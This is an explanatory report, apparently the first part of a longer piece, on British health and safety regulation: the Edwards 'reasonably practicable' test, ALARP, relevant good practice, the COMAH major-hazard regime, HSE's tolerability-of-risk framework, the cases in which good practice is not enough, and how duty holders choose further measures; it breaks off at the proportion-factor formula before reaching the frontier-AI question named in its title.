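# When Good Practice Is Not Enough: HSE's Expectations for Major Hazards, and Whether Frontier AI Fits Them

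## What do good practice and reasonable practicability mean in British safety law?

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work activities in Great Britain. It covers building sites, fairgrounds, chemical works, offshore oil platforms and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and the law it enforces protects the public as well as workers. The person or organisation that creates a risk, which HSE calls the duty holder, has primary responsibility for controlling it. The law requires duty holders to control risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that Parliament wrote into statute and the courts have interpreted. To judge whether a duty holder has done enough, HSE's inspectors usually rely on more concrete standards of risk control, which HSE recognises as good practice.

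### The general duties

The main statute is the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Under section 2, an employer must protect its employees' health, safety and welfare at work so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty covers plant and systems of work, the handling and storage of substances, training and supervision, and the state of the workplace. Section 3 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way it runs its "undertaking" does not expose people outside its employment to risks to their health or safety. HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* defines "undertaking" as enterprise or business, so the section protects the family living beside a refinery as well as the contractor working inside it.

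An employer can breach section 3 before anyone comes to harm, because the courts have ruled that "risk" there means the possibility of danger. HSE explains this in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), known as R2P2, which sets out how it makes decisions about risk. But HSE expects duty holders to deal only with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, and would include a remote event such as a severe earthquake only if the consequences could be grave enough, as at a major hazard site (one where a single event could harm many people).

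Both sections set a goal and let the duty holder choose the method, so neither names any safety equipment. A statute that listed approved valves and alarms would go out of date with each change in technology. HSE argues that setting goals instead gives innovators and investors a stable law while leaving room for better protective measures. The detail is in regulations, codes of practice and guidance. Some regulations prescribe specific precautions, and some impose absolute duties with no defence of reasonable practicability. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's introductory guide for staff, acknowledges that when the law sets only a goal, it can be difficult to decide whether a duty holder has met it, because both the duty holder and the inspector have to exercise judgement.

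### The test in Edwards

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the 1974 Act, and its leading interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a mining case decided by the Court of Appeal in 1949. A fall from the unsupported side of a mine roadway at Marine Colliery had killed a timberman. The Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty on the mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road. According to a summary by the advice charity CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), the owner could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

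In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", that the measures for averting it would involve. It must take those measures unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board did not have to shore up every roadway in the mine, only those that needed it. The court decided the case on the Board's failure to assess which ones did.

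In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an organisation adopts a measure when the benefits exceed the costs. Under the Edwards test, it must adopt the measure unless the costs exceed the benefits by a gross margin, so a precaution can cost more than the harm it prevents and still be compulsory. The size of that margin depends partly on the size of the initial risk, and there is no simple formula for it.

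HSE illustrates the test with two extreme cases. Spending £1m to prevent five staff from suffering bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate. Spending £1m to prevent a major explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. These cases make the principle clear, but real decisions also depend on likelihood. HSE defines a risk as a likelihood together with an effect, and the explosion example gives only the effect. Suppose the plant will run for thirty years and the measure would remove the danger entirely. If the explosion would otherwise have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the £1m prevents 4.5 expected deaths. If the annual chance is one in a billion, it prevents about 4.5 millionths of an expected death, and the spending is no longer obviously proportionate.

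Safety specialists usually call the outcome of this test ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning the level to which a duty holder must reduce a risk. HSE treats the term as interchangeable with the statutory "so far as is reasonably practicable", except in formal legal documents, which must use the words of the statute. HSE warns its staff that accidents can still happen when risks are ALARP, and that ALARP does not entitle them to insist on every control anyone can think of. It also accepts that bringing old plant fully up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, although a partial upgrade may be.

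The phrase "gross disproportion" comes from the judgment and does not appear in the general duties. Nail (2025), of the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that a 2011 opinion in the UK's highest court described the test as "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. HSE's published guidance still applies it.

### Relevant good practice

In the great majority of cases, nobody carries out the Edwards computation afresh. The system would be unworkable if every employer had to do so for every ladder, solvent and forklift. Instead, the inspector compares the precautions in place with those HSE would normally expect to see in such circumstances, which are known as relevant good practice.

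In *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), HSE defines good practice as a standard of risk control that it has judged will satisfy the law when a duty holder applies it properly to a case it fits. A sound standard for one type of storage tank may have little bearing on another, and a duty holder can apply the right standard badly. Much of the argument between inspectors and duty holders is about whether a standard fits the case and has been applied properly, since HSE has already settled its content after discussion with employers, unions, trade associations and others.

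The sources of good practice differ in weight:

1. Approved Codes of Practice come first, because they have a special legal status. If a prosecutor proves that a duty holder did not follow the relevant provisions of a code, the court will find the duty holder at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. A duty holder that does follow the code has done enough on the matters the code addresses.
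2. HSE's own guidance comes next. It lacks that effect in court, but HSE has already recognised it as good practice.
3. Other written material may qualify if HSE recognises it. This group includes guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as the British Standards Institution or the International Organization for Standardization, and guidance that a trade federation or professional institution has agreed for its sector.
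4. Unwritten practice can count too, provided that it is well defined and established across an industry.

In R2P2, HSE classifies sources of good practice slightly differently. It treats prescriptive legislation, approved codes and government guidance as authoritative, and says it would also consider standards and sector guidance, depending partly on how generally accepted they are.

Good practice can replace a fresh calculation of risk against sacrifice because it already reflects much of that calculation. Before HSE recognises a standard as good practice, it must be satisfied that the standard takes account, where relevant, of individual and societal risks, the sacrifice and benefits involved, and technical feasibility. The standard should also favour eliminating a hazard, or controlling it at source with physical engineering, over relying on procedures and protective equipment. HSE may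 then accept proper application of the standard as a sufficient demonstration of part or all of the calculation. For example, if good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, the employer must provide one and cannot justify leaving it off by arguing that people use the machine only briefly.

A duty holder may depart from good practice, but it must then show that its alternative controls the risk at least as well. HSE normally treats good practice as the minimum standard of protection, and in most cases the law requires nothing more. HSE inquires further only when a situation is high-hazard, complex or new.

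The minimum standard can change when new technology improves a control or makes it cheaper, or when people learn that a hazard is worse than they thought. New plant has to meet current good practice from the start. For existing plant, the operator compares the plant with current good practice and brings it up to that standard so far as is reasonably practicable.

HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which it uses to mean a standard of control above the legal minimum. A company may adopt such a standard to lead its field or because it has reached an agreement with its staff. This does not legally oblige its competitors to follow, and the company may later return to the ordinary standard. HSE instructs its staff not to enforce a "best practice" standard until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. Designers of new plant can still compare their designs with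 the safety levels of "best practice" designs.

Good practice also has no independent basis in statute. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), once part of HSE, applies the same legal test at nuclear sites. Its 2026 policy emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept which the law does not prescribe, as Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. Statute sets the duty, and good practice is evidence that a duty holder has met it.

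### The major-hazard regimes

For most work, the general duties and ordinary regulations are enough, and an inspector may never see the employer's reasoning unless something prompts a visit. Where one accident could kill many people, the law also requires the employer to explain its precautions to a regulator. HSE describes three ways to do this, from least to most strict: the duty holder notifies the regulator of the hazard, writes a safety case showing that it has the hazard under control, or operates under a licence with specific conditions. These arrangements take a lot of effort on both sides, so HSE generally treats them as a last resort.

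Onshore, the principal regime is *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, known as COMAH. It applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. Most are in the chemical industry, but they also include fuel stores, explosives sites and some nuclear sites. HSE enforces the regulations jointly with the environmental agencies, and ONR takes HSE's place at nuclear establishments. All operators must notify the regulators and write a major accident prevention policy. Those holding larger, "upper tier" quantities must also prepare an emergency plan and a safety report. According to HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, the report describes the possible major accidents, their probability or the conditions in which they might occur, and the measures for preventing them and limiting their effects. The operator must review the report at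 least every five years. If there is evidence that a site's precautions are seriously deficient, the regulators must prohibit its operation.

HSE does not read the general duty in COMAH as a demand for every conceivable measure, although the wording sounds stricter than that of the 1974 Act. Regulation 5 requires operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to limit the harm to people and the environment if one happens, and it does not mention reasonable practicability. HSE reasons that a duty to limit the consequences of accidents, as well as to prevent them, implies that operators cannot eliminate all risk, so enforcement must be proportionate. Its principle for prevention is ALARP for risks to people and the best available technology for risks to the environment. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an older circular for inspectors, explicitly equated "all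 measures necessary" with ALARP. HSE has since withdrawn the circular, but its current explanation of the regulations supports a similar reading.

COMAH does change when an operator must justify its precautions. The Coal Board had to justify itself after a man had died, whereas a COMAH operator must demonstrate to the authority that it has taken all measures necessary, even if its plant has never had an accident.

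Offshore oil and gas installations come under a comparable regime, centred on the safety case. Nuclear sites need a licence, and ONR's inspectors assess the operator's safety case. ONR gives them a guide, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, for judging whether the operator's measures go far enough.

### The tolerability of risk framework

The Edwards test weighs the sacrifice a measure requires against the risk it would reduce, so on its own it would allow a very dangerous activity to continue if every remaining precaution were ruinously expensive. To prevent this, HSE uses its tolerability of risk framework to consider how large the remaining risk is. HSE first published the framework in 1988 for nuclear power stations, and R2P2 extended it to work hazards in general. The framework has three regions, and R2P2 gives indicative figures for the boundaries between them for the risk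 of death.

| Region | Individual risk of death per year | HSE's position |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the duty holder can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | People will live with the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that the duty holder assesses it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it periodically |
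| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million, for workers and public alike | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

Calling a risk "tolerable" is weaker than calling it acceptable. It means that society is willing to live with the risk in return for a benefit, and believes that someone is controlling it properly. Risk figures normally refer to a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest to a nuclear site. An employer therefore cannot lower the figure by rotating staff so that each person spends less time in danger.

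The upper limits are high. A worker who spent forty years at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would have roughly a 4% chance of dying from it. R2P2 gives 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, as a typical background risk of death, and the lower boundary is about one ten-thousandth of that.

HSE itself says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual fatality rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting and forestry and 1 in 388,565 in services, both far below the worker limit. Outright bans are also rare. One example is the 1967 ban on the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose physical properties make exposure very hard to control. Most regulated activity falls in the middle region, where the ALARP test determines how far risks must be reduced.

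The numbers are guidelines, and HSE does not decide by them alone. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public a year, which is within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because landlords who skipped cheap safety checks were endangering tenants and the public minded about it. HSE says that the framework has not changed since and that it still relies on it, but stresses that the framework describes the regulator's decisions and is not a guide for duty holders. The framework's interpretation in the nuclear industry is being challenged, and in March 2026 ministers promised an independent expert panel to review it, according to the statement carried by Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026).

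Individual risk is also a poor measure of the potential for disaster, because a plant can pose a small risk to each of its neighbours and still be able to kill hundreds of them at once. For a single major industrial activity, R2P2 proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived its criteria for such accidents from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE cautions that the criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not hold for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

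## When does HSE say that good practice is not enough?

HSE presumes that good practice satisfies the law, but it asks for more in five situations: when there is no good practice for the activity, when the good practice does not cover the case, when it is out of date, when one accident might kill many people, and when the risk is still significant after the duty holder has done everything that good practice calls for. These triggers are spread across several documents for inspectors, and the wording differs between them. Under some versions almost every major hazard site would have to look for further measures, and under others far fewer would.

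### The wording of the 2003 guidance

HSE's 2003 guidance on assessing compliance gives the fullest account of when good practice is not enough. Duty holders must, as a minimum, apply relevant good practice (paragraph 3.4). In paragraph 3.6, HSE accepts that good practice alone "may be sufficient" to show that risks are ALARP. Its example is the supply of equipment, where recognised standards give designers, manufacturers and importers a realistic way to meet their duties under section 6 of the 1974 Act.

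Meeting good practice alone may not be enough to comply with the law, depending on "the level of risk and complexity of the situation" (paragraph 3.7). HSE gives the example of an activity that could harm large numbers of people in a single event and whose circumstances are "not fully within the scope of the good practice". The law may then require additional measures.

Suppose that a storage standard assumes a single tank of flammable liquid in open country. An operator with twenty such tanks beside a housing estate meets both conditions, because the hazard is high and the standard does not fit the site. An operator with one large tank in open country may also have a high hazard, but the standard fits its site. A small workshop with an odd layout may not be fully covered by any standard, but it could not hurt many people at once. However, HSE introduces the two conditions with "for example",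 and the general rule before them is wider, so an inspector could rely on the level of risk or the complexity of a site without showing that both conditions hold.

The paragraph uses the word "may" throughout. A duty holder in this position has to consider whether other measures would reduce the risk further and adopt any that are reasonably practicable, though there may be none.

HSE's wording is broader for new plant. Under paragraph 3.12, new plant should conform to current good practice "as a starting point", and the duty holder should then consider other options to see whether further risk reductions are reasonably practicable. HSE does not limit this to high hazards or to gaps in the standards, so, read literally, it applies to a new bakery as much as to a new refinery. HSE does not explain the difference there, but one likely reason is that moving a control room on a drawing is much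 cheaper than rebuilding it.

For existing plant, paragraph 3.11 uses the current situation as the baseline. The duty holder weighs the cost of each improvement against the risk it would remove, and should also consider whether the good practice itself is still adequate.

### Gaps in good practice

New technology is the clearest example of an activity with no good practice of its own. HSE's introductory guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, covers it under "first principles". The duty holder should follow good practice as far as it can, then consider whether it can do more to reduce the risk. If it can, HSE presumes that it will, subject to weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Some good practice will usually apply, because few activities are entirely new. A plant that runs an untried chemical reaction still has pressure vessels, pipework and electrical equipment, all of which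 are covered by established standards.

Gaps in good practice also occur outside new technology. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular since withdrawn, HSE acknowledged that good practice may not exist for some of the hazards it regulates through safety cases, or may not be relevant to them. The circular was for inspectors in HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate (HID), which assessed safety cases and safety reports.

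ONR takes a similar view of nuclear sites, where hazards are often high and situations complex or novel. ONR's guide for inspectors, NS-TAST-GD-005, describes relevant good practice as "less helpful for novel or unusual circumstances", where it is "usually only a starting point for a more detailed demonstration". The duty holder then has more to demonstrate, but it may also be able to justify an approach that differs from the available good practice. ONR expects the duty holder to document the options it considered, including partial measures and combinations, and to explain its choice.

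A design does not stay novel for ever. If a company builds several reactors to the same design, ONR is willing to treat the last one built as a template for the next, provided the overall nuclear safety risks are low, the timescales are reasonable and the company's case is suitable. The company can then generally avoid reopening ALARP arguments it has already settled, although it must still take account of lessons from construction and operation and of differences between sites. Under ONR's policy of September 2026, which Wangmo reported, inspectors can also look for good practice in international sources and in sectors beyond nuclear, so they are more likely to find something relevant.

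More often, good practice exists but is too narrow. In its HID circular, HSE said of onshore industries that "most guidance does not adequately deal with risks to the public". A code might specify the right valve for a tank without reference to how many people live downwind. If HSE was right, good practice did not fully cover most onshore major hazard sites with close neighbours, so those sites met both conditions in the 2003 illustration. The circular is old and the guidance may have improved since. But HSE also made duty holders responsible for showing that good practice was relevant and up to date, so an operator could not simply cite a code and leave the inspector to find the gap.

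Good practice changes over time, so an operator that follows an old code exactly may fall short of what is now reasonably practicable. In the HID circular, HSE said that applying the ALARP principle meant "challenging the adequacy of existing measures". It also expected duty holders to adopt new technology unless they could demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally". That standard is hard to meet because, as HSE noted in the same circular, estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

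### Large accidents and remaining risk

HSE's documents differ on whether the potential for disaster is enough by itself to require more than good practice. The 2003 illustration pairs it with a gap in the good practice. In the introductory guide, HSE lists "high hazards, complex or novel situations" as alternatives, and says that in all of them it builds on good practice with more formal techniques. *Expert guidance on risk management*, an earlier HSE index page, similarly describes the ALARP guidance as meant either for unusual work, where good practice is not yet established, or for work with a risk of disaster, such as petrochemical and nuclear installations.

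In its withdrawn circular on COMAH, HSE said it would accept relevant good practice as meeting the operator's duty on two conditions. The societal risk, meaning the relation between how often an accident may happen and how many people it would kill, had to be broadly acceptable, and no person or group could face a relatively high individual risk that was not ALARP. A site capable of killing hundreds could therefore rely on good practice alone, provided such an accident was improbable enough.

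These texts are easiest to reconcile if the potential for disaster always requires an operator to ask whether further measures are needed, and likelihood helps determine how much the operator must do to answer. But HSE is wary of letting operators rely on likelihood. Where the potential consequences are high, its 2003 guidance gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice "than to arguments about the probability of failure". An operator therefore cannot expect to justify leaving out a sound engineering safeguard merely by estimating that failure is very unlikely.

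HSE went further in the HID circular. Where uncertainty was large, or the worst case would create significant societal risk, it expected duty holders to adopt any measure that was "prima-facie reasonable", meaning reasonable at first sight. It would invoke the precautionary principle on two conditions:

1. There was good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood was remote. The reason could be empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis.
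2. The scientific information was so uncertain that nobody could confidently use a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a particular measure.

HSE did not need to wait for an accident, because a plausible causal hypothesis is enough. The second condition affects new activities most. The operator of a common type of chlorine store can estimate its failure rate from many years of experience at similar stores, but a first-of-a-kind process has no such record, so its operator would find it much harder to show that its societal risk was broadly acceptable.

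The last trigger is the risk that remains once good practice is in place. Under the COMAH circular, what HSE required depended on which of the tolerability framework's three regions this risk fell in. If an individual's remaining risk of death was broadly acceptable (below 1 in 1 million a year), the operator could base its demonstration on codes, standards and established good practice, as long as these were up to date and relevant. If the risk was tolerable, HSE required a demonstration specific to the case. If it was intolerable, the operator had to reduce it almost regardless of cost.

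This is the broadest trigger, because most regulated activity falls in the tolerable region. An operator could follow an up-to-date code that fitted its site and still have to explain why it had not done more. HSE expected there to be nothing further to do, short of closing the plant, only "in a minority of circumstances". It softened the demand by asking for less analysis where the risk was lower, and suggested that operators could start with a representative set of accidents and work through the rest later.

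The HID circular was less demanding. In it, HSE told inspectors to decide first whether good practice made the risks at each site ALARP, and to look for further options only if it did not. If neither HSE nor the operator could identify another measure that seemed reasonable at first sight, the risks counted as ALARP.

Societal risk can make good practice insufficient even when the risk to each person is broadly acceptable. Suppose the worst accident at a site would kill 2,000 neighbours and has a 1 in 2 million chance of happening each year. Each neighbour's risk from that accident is broadly acceptable. To judge the site as a whole, HSE, in its COMAH circular, started from the benchmark of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. It assumed that the limiting frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, and that the broadly acceptable region begins about a hundred times lower. For 2,000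 deaths, the limiting frequency is therefore 1 in 200,000 a year, and the broadly acceptable region begins at about 1 in 20 million. The site's 1 in 2 million falls between them, so good practice alone would not have been enough.

Yet HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". It asked operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily, and thought larger improvements might have to wait until operators replaced old plant. HSE could therefore expect more than good practice for the accidents that make a site a major hazard, but not be prepared to compel it.

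ONR also looks at remaining risk. It has nine numerical targets, each with an upper level and a lower objective. A risk above the upper level is unacceptable, and one below the lower objective is broadly acceptable. A new facility should at least meet the upper levels, but meeting them does not show that its risks are ALARP, and ONR expects the duty holder to have considered other options. Below the lower objectives, ONR will not usually seek further improvement, although the legal duty still applies.

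### Decision types A, B and C

Offshore oil and gas companies often face these questions, so their trade association, Oil & Gas UK, published a method for sorting them in *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014). The guidance is voluntary and replaced a 1999 framework from the association's predecessor. A company considers how new the activity is, how well it understands the risk, and how much partners, regulators and the public are likely to care, then places the decision on a scale with three reference points.

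| Type | Activity | Risk and uncertainty | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal, well-understood business with well-defined good practice | Well understood, with minimal uncertainty | Good practice |
| B | New to the company or the area, or infrequent, with good practice that is poorly defined or that several options would meet | Some uncertainty, but established data and methods apply | Good practice plus engineering risk assessment |
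| C | New and unproven, a prototype or a first use, with no established good practice for the whole activity | Significant uncertainty, unproven methods or disagreement among experts | Good practice and risk assessment plus a precautionary approach |

In every row, the company must follow good practice or use a measure that works at least as well. The rows differ in how much more it must do.

Oil & Gas UK includes no pure type A decision among its worked cases, since companies are unlikely to need a framework to follow an accepted code. The nearest case, on the borderline between types A and B, is about how often to service pressure safety valves, which stop equipment from bursting. An industry code set intervals of between one and six years, depending on a valve's failure history. These were too coarse for a platform with many hundreds of valves, whose failure rates varied by a factor of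 almost 100 with the fluid they handled. The operator therefore used the code as an outline and calculated a maximum interval for each valve through a risk assessment. It set the limit on remaining risk so low that reducing that risk further would have justified spending less than £100. It then shortened the interval for valves with a poor record and did not extend it for valves with no record.

The type B example concerns a new well 8 km from an existing platform where people lived and worked. The company had to decide whether to fit an isolation valve on the seabed, which would cut off the flow if the pipe rising to the platform broke. Good practice did not settle the question because some comparable North Sea pipelines had such valves and others did not. Without the valve, the new pipe would add 4 in 100,000 a year to an individual risk of 3 in 10,000, leaving the total in the tolerable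 region. But modelling showed that flames could reach the underside of the platform's refuge and the nearby lifeboats. A fuller risk assessment and a cost-benefit analysis found that fitting the valve was reasonably practicable. The methods were familiar and the data adequate, so the company did not need to take a precautionary approach.

Type C applied to a corroding steel caisson, a large vertical pipe beneath a gas platform that had operated for about 20 years. It hung directly above the platform's gas export pipeline. Two of the operator's twelve caissons had failed, although neither failure had caused further damage. The operator knew very little about this one's condition and could not test whether the pipeline's isolation valve would close. The platform normally held 76 people, and a planned maintenance campaign would raise the number to 300.

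The operator estimated that the caisson had a 0.8% to 5.6% chance of failing each year and, if it fell, a 17% to 100% chance of hitting the pipeline. If the isolation valve then failed too, the operator put the chance of the gas igniting at 10% to 100%. Multiplying the optimistic figures gives about a 1 in 7,000 chance of a catastrophic fire each year. The pessimistic figures give about 1 in 18, roughly 400 times higher. The operator concluded that the individual risk was very probably intolerable and shut the platform down. It planned to inspect the caisson, fit a restraint to hold it up and investigate the isolation valve before restarting production, and to remove the caisson as soon as practicable.

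Although nothing about that platform was new, the decision was type C because the operator did not know the condition of its own equipment and the worst outcome was very bad. Novelty and old age are both common causes of such ignorance.

Oil & Gas UK accepts that a precautionary approach may lead a company to adopt measures whose cost appears grossly disproportionate. It reasons that when an assessment is this uncertain, the company cannot show with enough confidence that the risk would be ALARP without those measures. The company should consider the worst case that could really happen, but not hypothetical hazards for which there is no evidence.

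The scheme is broader than HSE's own approach in one respect. A decision can move towards type C because pressure groups are likely to object or the national media may take an interest. In its HID circular, HSE generally asked duty holders to consider only societal risk, not the wider public reaction, because it had already taken that reaction into account when designing the regulations.

### The limits HSE sets

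Even when one of these triggers applies, an inspector's discretion is limited. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE lists four "fallacies about ALARP" and explains to its staff why each is wrong.

A high standard does not become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it, since HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice". This limit matters most in a new industry, where the few existing firms may be the only source of experience. Inspectors cannot enforce a leading firm's practice as such, but a competitor may still have to consider it as an option. The competitor could not then justify rejecting it just by saying that HSE has not yet recognised it as good practice.

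A second fallacy is that inspectors can insist on every possible control. HSE warns its staff against this "belt and braces" approach of adding more and more barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. A measure that would be worth its cost on a plant with no other barriers may have a grossly disproportionate cost on a plant that already has five good ones, because it has less risk left to remove.

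Accidents and ill health can still happen when risks are ALARP, and it is another fallacy to think otherwise. The only way to remove a risk entirely is to stop the activity, which HSE calls "an uncomfortable thought for many people". HSE gives this as part of the reason why risk assessments feed into contingency planning. It also follows that an accident alone does not prove that the duty holder broke the law.

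The last fallacy is that ALARP means raising standards continually. HSE seeks continual improvement, but treats it separately from deciding whether a risk is low enough. Duty holders should review new methods of control from time to time, but whether they must adopt them depends on the usual test of gross disproportion. HSE should also accept a relaxation of requirements if evidence shows that a hazard is significantly less dangerous than people thought, provided that the new arrangements keep the risk ALARP.

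All three documents set the same formal test, but the two circulars for major hazards differed in emphasis from the introductory guide. In the COMAH circular, HSE described good practice as "subject to the process of continuous improvement". In the HID circular, it said that relaxations would be exceptional, and gave as examples a substance that proved far less toxic than expected and a large fall in the number of people at risk. An inspector who had read only the circulars would probably have demanded more of a refinery than one who had read only the introductory guide.

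### The current status of the documents

None of these documents is law, and several are no longer current guidance. In *Guidelines for HSE inspectors*, HSE (2025) announced that it was reviewing the ALARP guidelines it published in 2001 and updated in 2003. It referred readers to the National Archives for the earlier text, which it called "historical". HSE gave no date for finishing the review, and there was no sign of a published outcome by early December 2026.

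| Document | Intended readers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's 2003 guidance on good practice | HSE inspectors | Under review |
| HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* | New HSE staff | Belongs to the same set of guidance, so probably affected by the review |
| HSE's COMAH circular, SPC/Permissioning/37 | Major hazard inspectors | Withdrawn |
| HSE's HID circular, SPC/Permissioning/39 | Major hazard inspectors | Withdrawn |
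| R2P2 (2001) | The public and other outside readers | Archived, but HSE still relies on its tolerability framework |
| ONR's guide, NS-TAST-GD-005 | ONR inspectors | Current; issue 12.3 dates from October 2025 |
| Oil & Gas UK's guidance (2014) | Offshore companies | Voluntary |

The two circulars were internal instructions, which HSE published because outsiders might find them useful. The pages that mark them as withdrawn were updated in January 2026. HSE generally moves circulars to the National Archives once they are more than six years old, but these two are the only ones described as withdrawn in its published list, so age alone does not explain the label. HSE does not give a reason or name a replacement for either. The withdrawal therefore does not show that HSE has rejected their contents, but an inspector could no longer cite them as current instructions.

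This affects some triggers more than others. The COMAH circular was the clearest source for the rule that any remaining risk in the tolerable region calls for a case-specific demonstration, and for the statement that HSE would not enforce reductions in purely societal risk. The triggers for new technology, gaps in scope and outdated standards have firmer support, because they also appear in the guidance under review. HSE has said it does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework, which it is converting into web pages. It has given no such assurance about the guidelines on good practice.

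ONR's guide is the strongest current authority for treating good practice as only a starting point where circumstances are novel or the underlying risk is high. Its next scheduled review is in January 2029, but related documents are changing sooner. ONR consulted between July and September 2026 on a revision of its Safety Assessment Principles, the main standards its inspectors use to judge safety cases. ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). The government's work on definitions of risk is behind schedule, and Wangmo reported in September that some key clarifications were more than 90 days late.

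## How does a duty holder decide which further measures to take?

When a duty holder has to go beyond good practice, HSE expects it to list the further measures it could take and justify leaving any out. In most cases, engineering judgement is enough to decide which measures the law requires. In harder cases, the duty holder compares the cost of a measure with the monetary value of preventing the deaths it would avert. That comparison needs an estimate of how likely the accident is, and where nobody can give one, HSE takes a precautionary approach instead.

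### The five steps and the two questions

In paragraph 3.8 of its 2003 guidance, HSE gives five steps for a situation in which good practice alone may not be enough:

1. Review the accidents that could happen and the arrangements for preventing, controlling and mitigating them.
2. Identify the relevant good practice.
3. Comply with it, as far as it applies.
4. Ask whether any other measures would be effective in reducing the risks further.
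5. Determine which of those measures are reasonably practicable, and implement them.

The duty holder reaches step 4 only after complying with good practice, so it cannot substitute an extra safeguard for an established one. At step 4 it considers only whether a measure would work, and it considers cost at step 5. If it discards expensive ideas before writing them down, an inspector cannot check the decision to reject them.

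In its withdrawn COMAH circular, SPC/Permissioning/37, HSE put the last two steps as questions for the operator to answer about its major accidents: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator was to answer the first by going through its operations systematically and listing possible measures. HSE commissioned a database of such measures, and another of their costs, to help its assessors judge whether an operator could do more. The operator could answer the second in words or figures, depending on how high the risk was. The operator had to implement a measure unless the answer showed gross disproportion.

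A large chemical site may have hundreds of possible accidents. Some operators therefore chose a representative set and plotted each accident on a chart by its frequency and the number of people it would kill. They divided the chart into the three regions of the tolerability framework. In the middle region, they looked for measures beyond good practice, starting with the most frequent accidents of a given severity. They then did the same for less severe accidents.

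In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE tells its staff that common sense and professional judgement are often enough to make these decisions without calculation. If a measure is clearly very expensive and would reduce the risk only marginally, the risk is probably ALARP already. If a measure is simple or cheap and would reduce the risk significantly, the duty holder should adopt it. HSE reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for less clear-cut cases, which often arise in high-hazard industries or with new technology that could have serious consequences.

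R2P2 gives an example of a decision made without such an analysis. Pinner Fair draws about 50,000 people a year into the narrow central streets of a London suburb. In 1993, HSE watched showmen set up, run and dismantle the rides, and compared what it saw with codes of practice and similar events. It ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". One hazard was that showmen dismantled rides while crowds were still there. The local authority, the emergency services and the showmen's guild agreed on changes, and HSE found significant improvements the following year.

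### Removing the hazard before controlling it

The preference for eliminating hazards that HSE looks for in good practice also guides the choice of further measures. Engineers call eliminating or reducing a hazard "inherent safety", because safety then depends less on controlling the hazard. R2P2 also says that measures that protect everyone are better than those that protect one person at a time.

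For a store of toxic gas, the operator would first ask whether the process could use a harmless substance instead. If not, it might keep less gas on site, then consider a stronger tank or an automatic shut-off valve. It would turn to written instructions for closing a valve by hand, or to breathing masks, only after considering those measures. Keeping less gas on site limits the size of a release even if nobody acts, whereas an instruction works only if someone remembers it and has time to follow it.

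But removing a hazard from one place can increase the risk somewhere else. In its withdrawn HID circular, SPC/Permissioning/39, HSE gave the example of a site that replaces a bulk tank with drums. A release from a drum would be smaller and endanger fewer neighbours, but workers would have to keep changing the drums. The operator must subtract this added risk from the benefit, to the extent that the operator controls that risk. In R2P2, HSE similarly notes that banning a solvent may lead firms to use a more hazardous one.

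When several measures are available, the duty holder must implement every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. HSE said in the HID circular that the law does not allow it to accept a less protective option on the grounds that the option is significantly cheaper.

### The proportion factor

When judgement does not settle the matter, the duty holder can express both sides in money and calculate a proportion factor:

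**Proportion factor = (cost of the measure ÷ deaths prevented) ÷ value of preventing a death**

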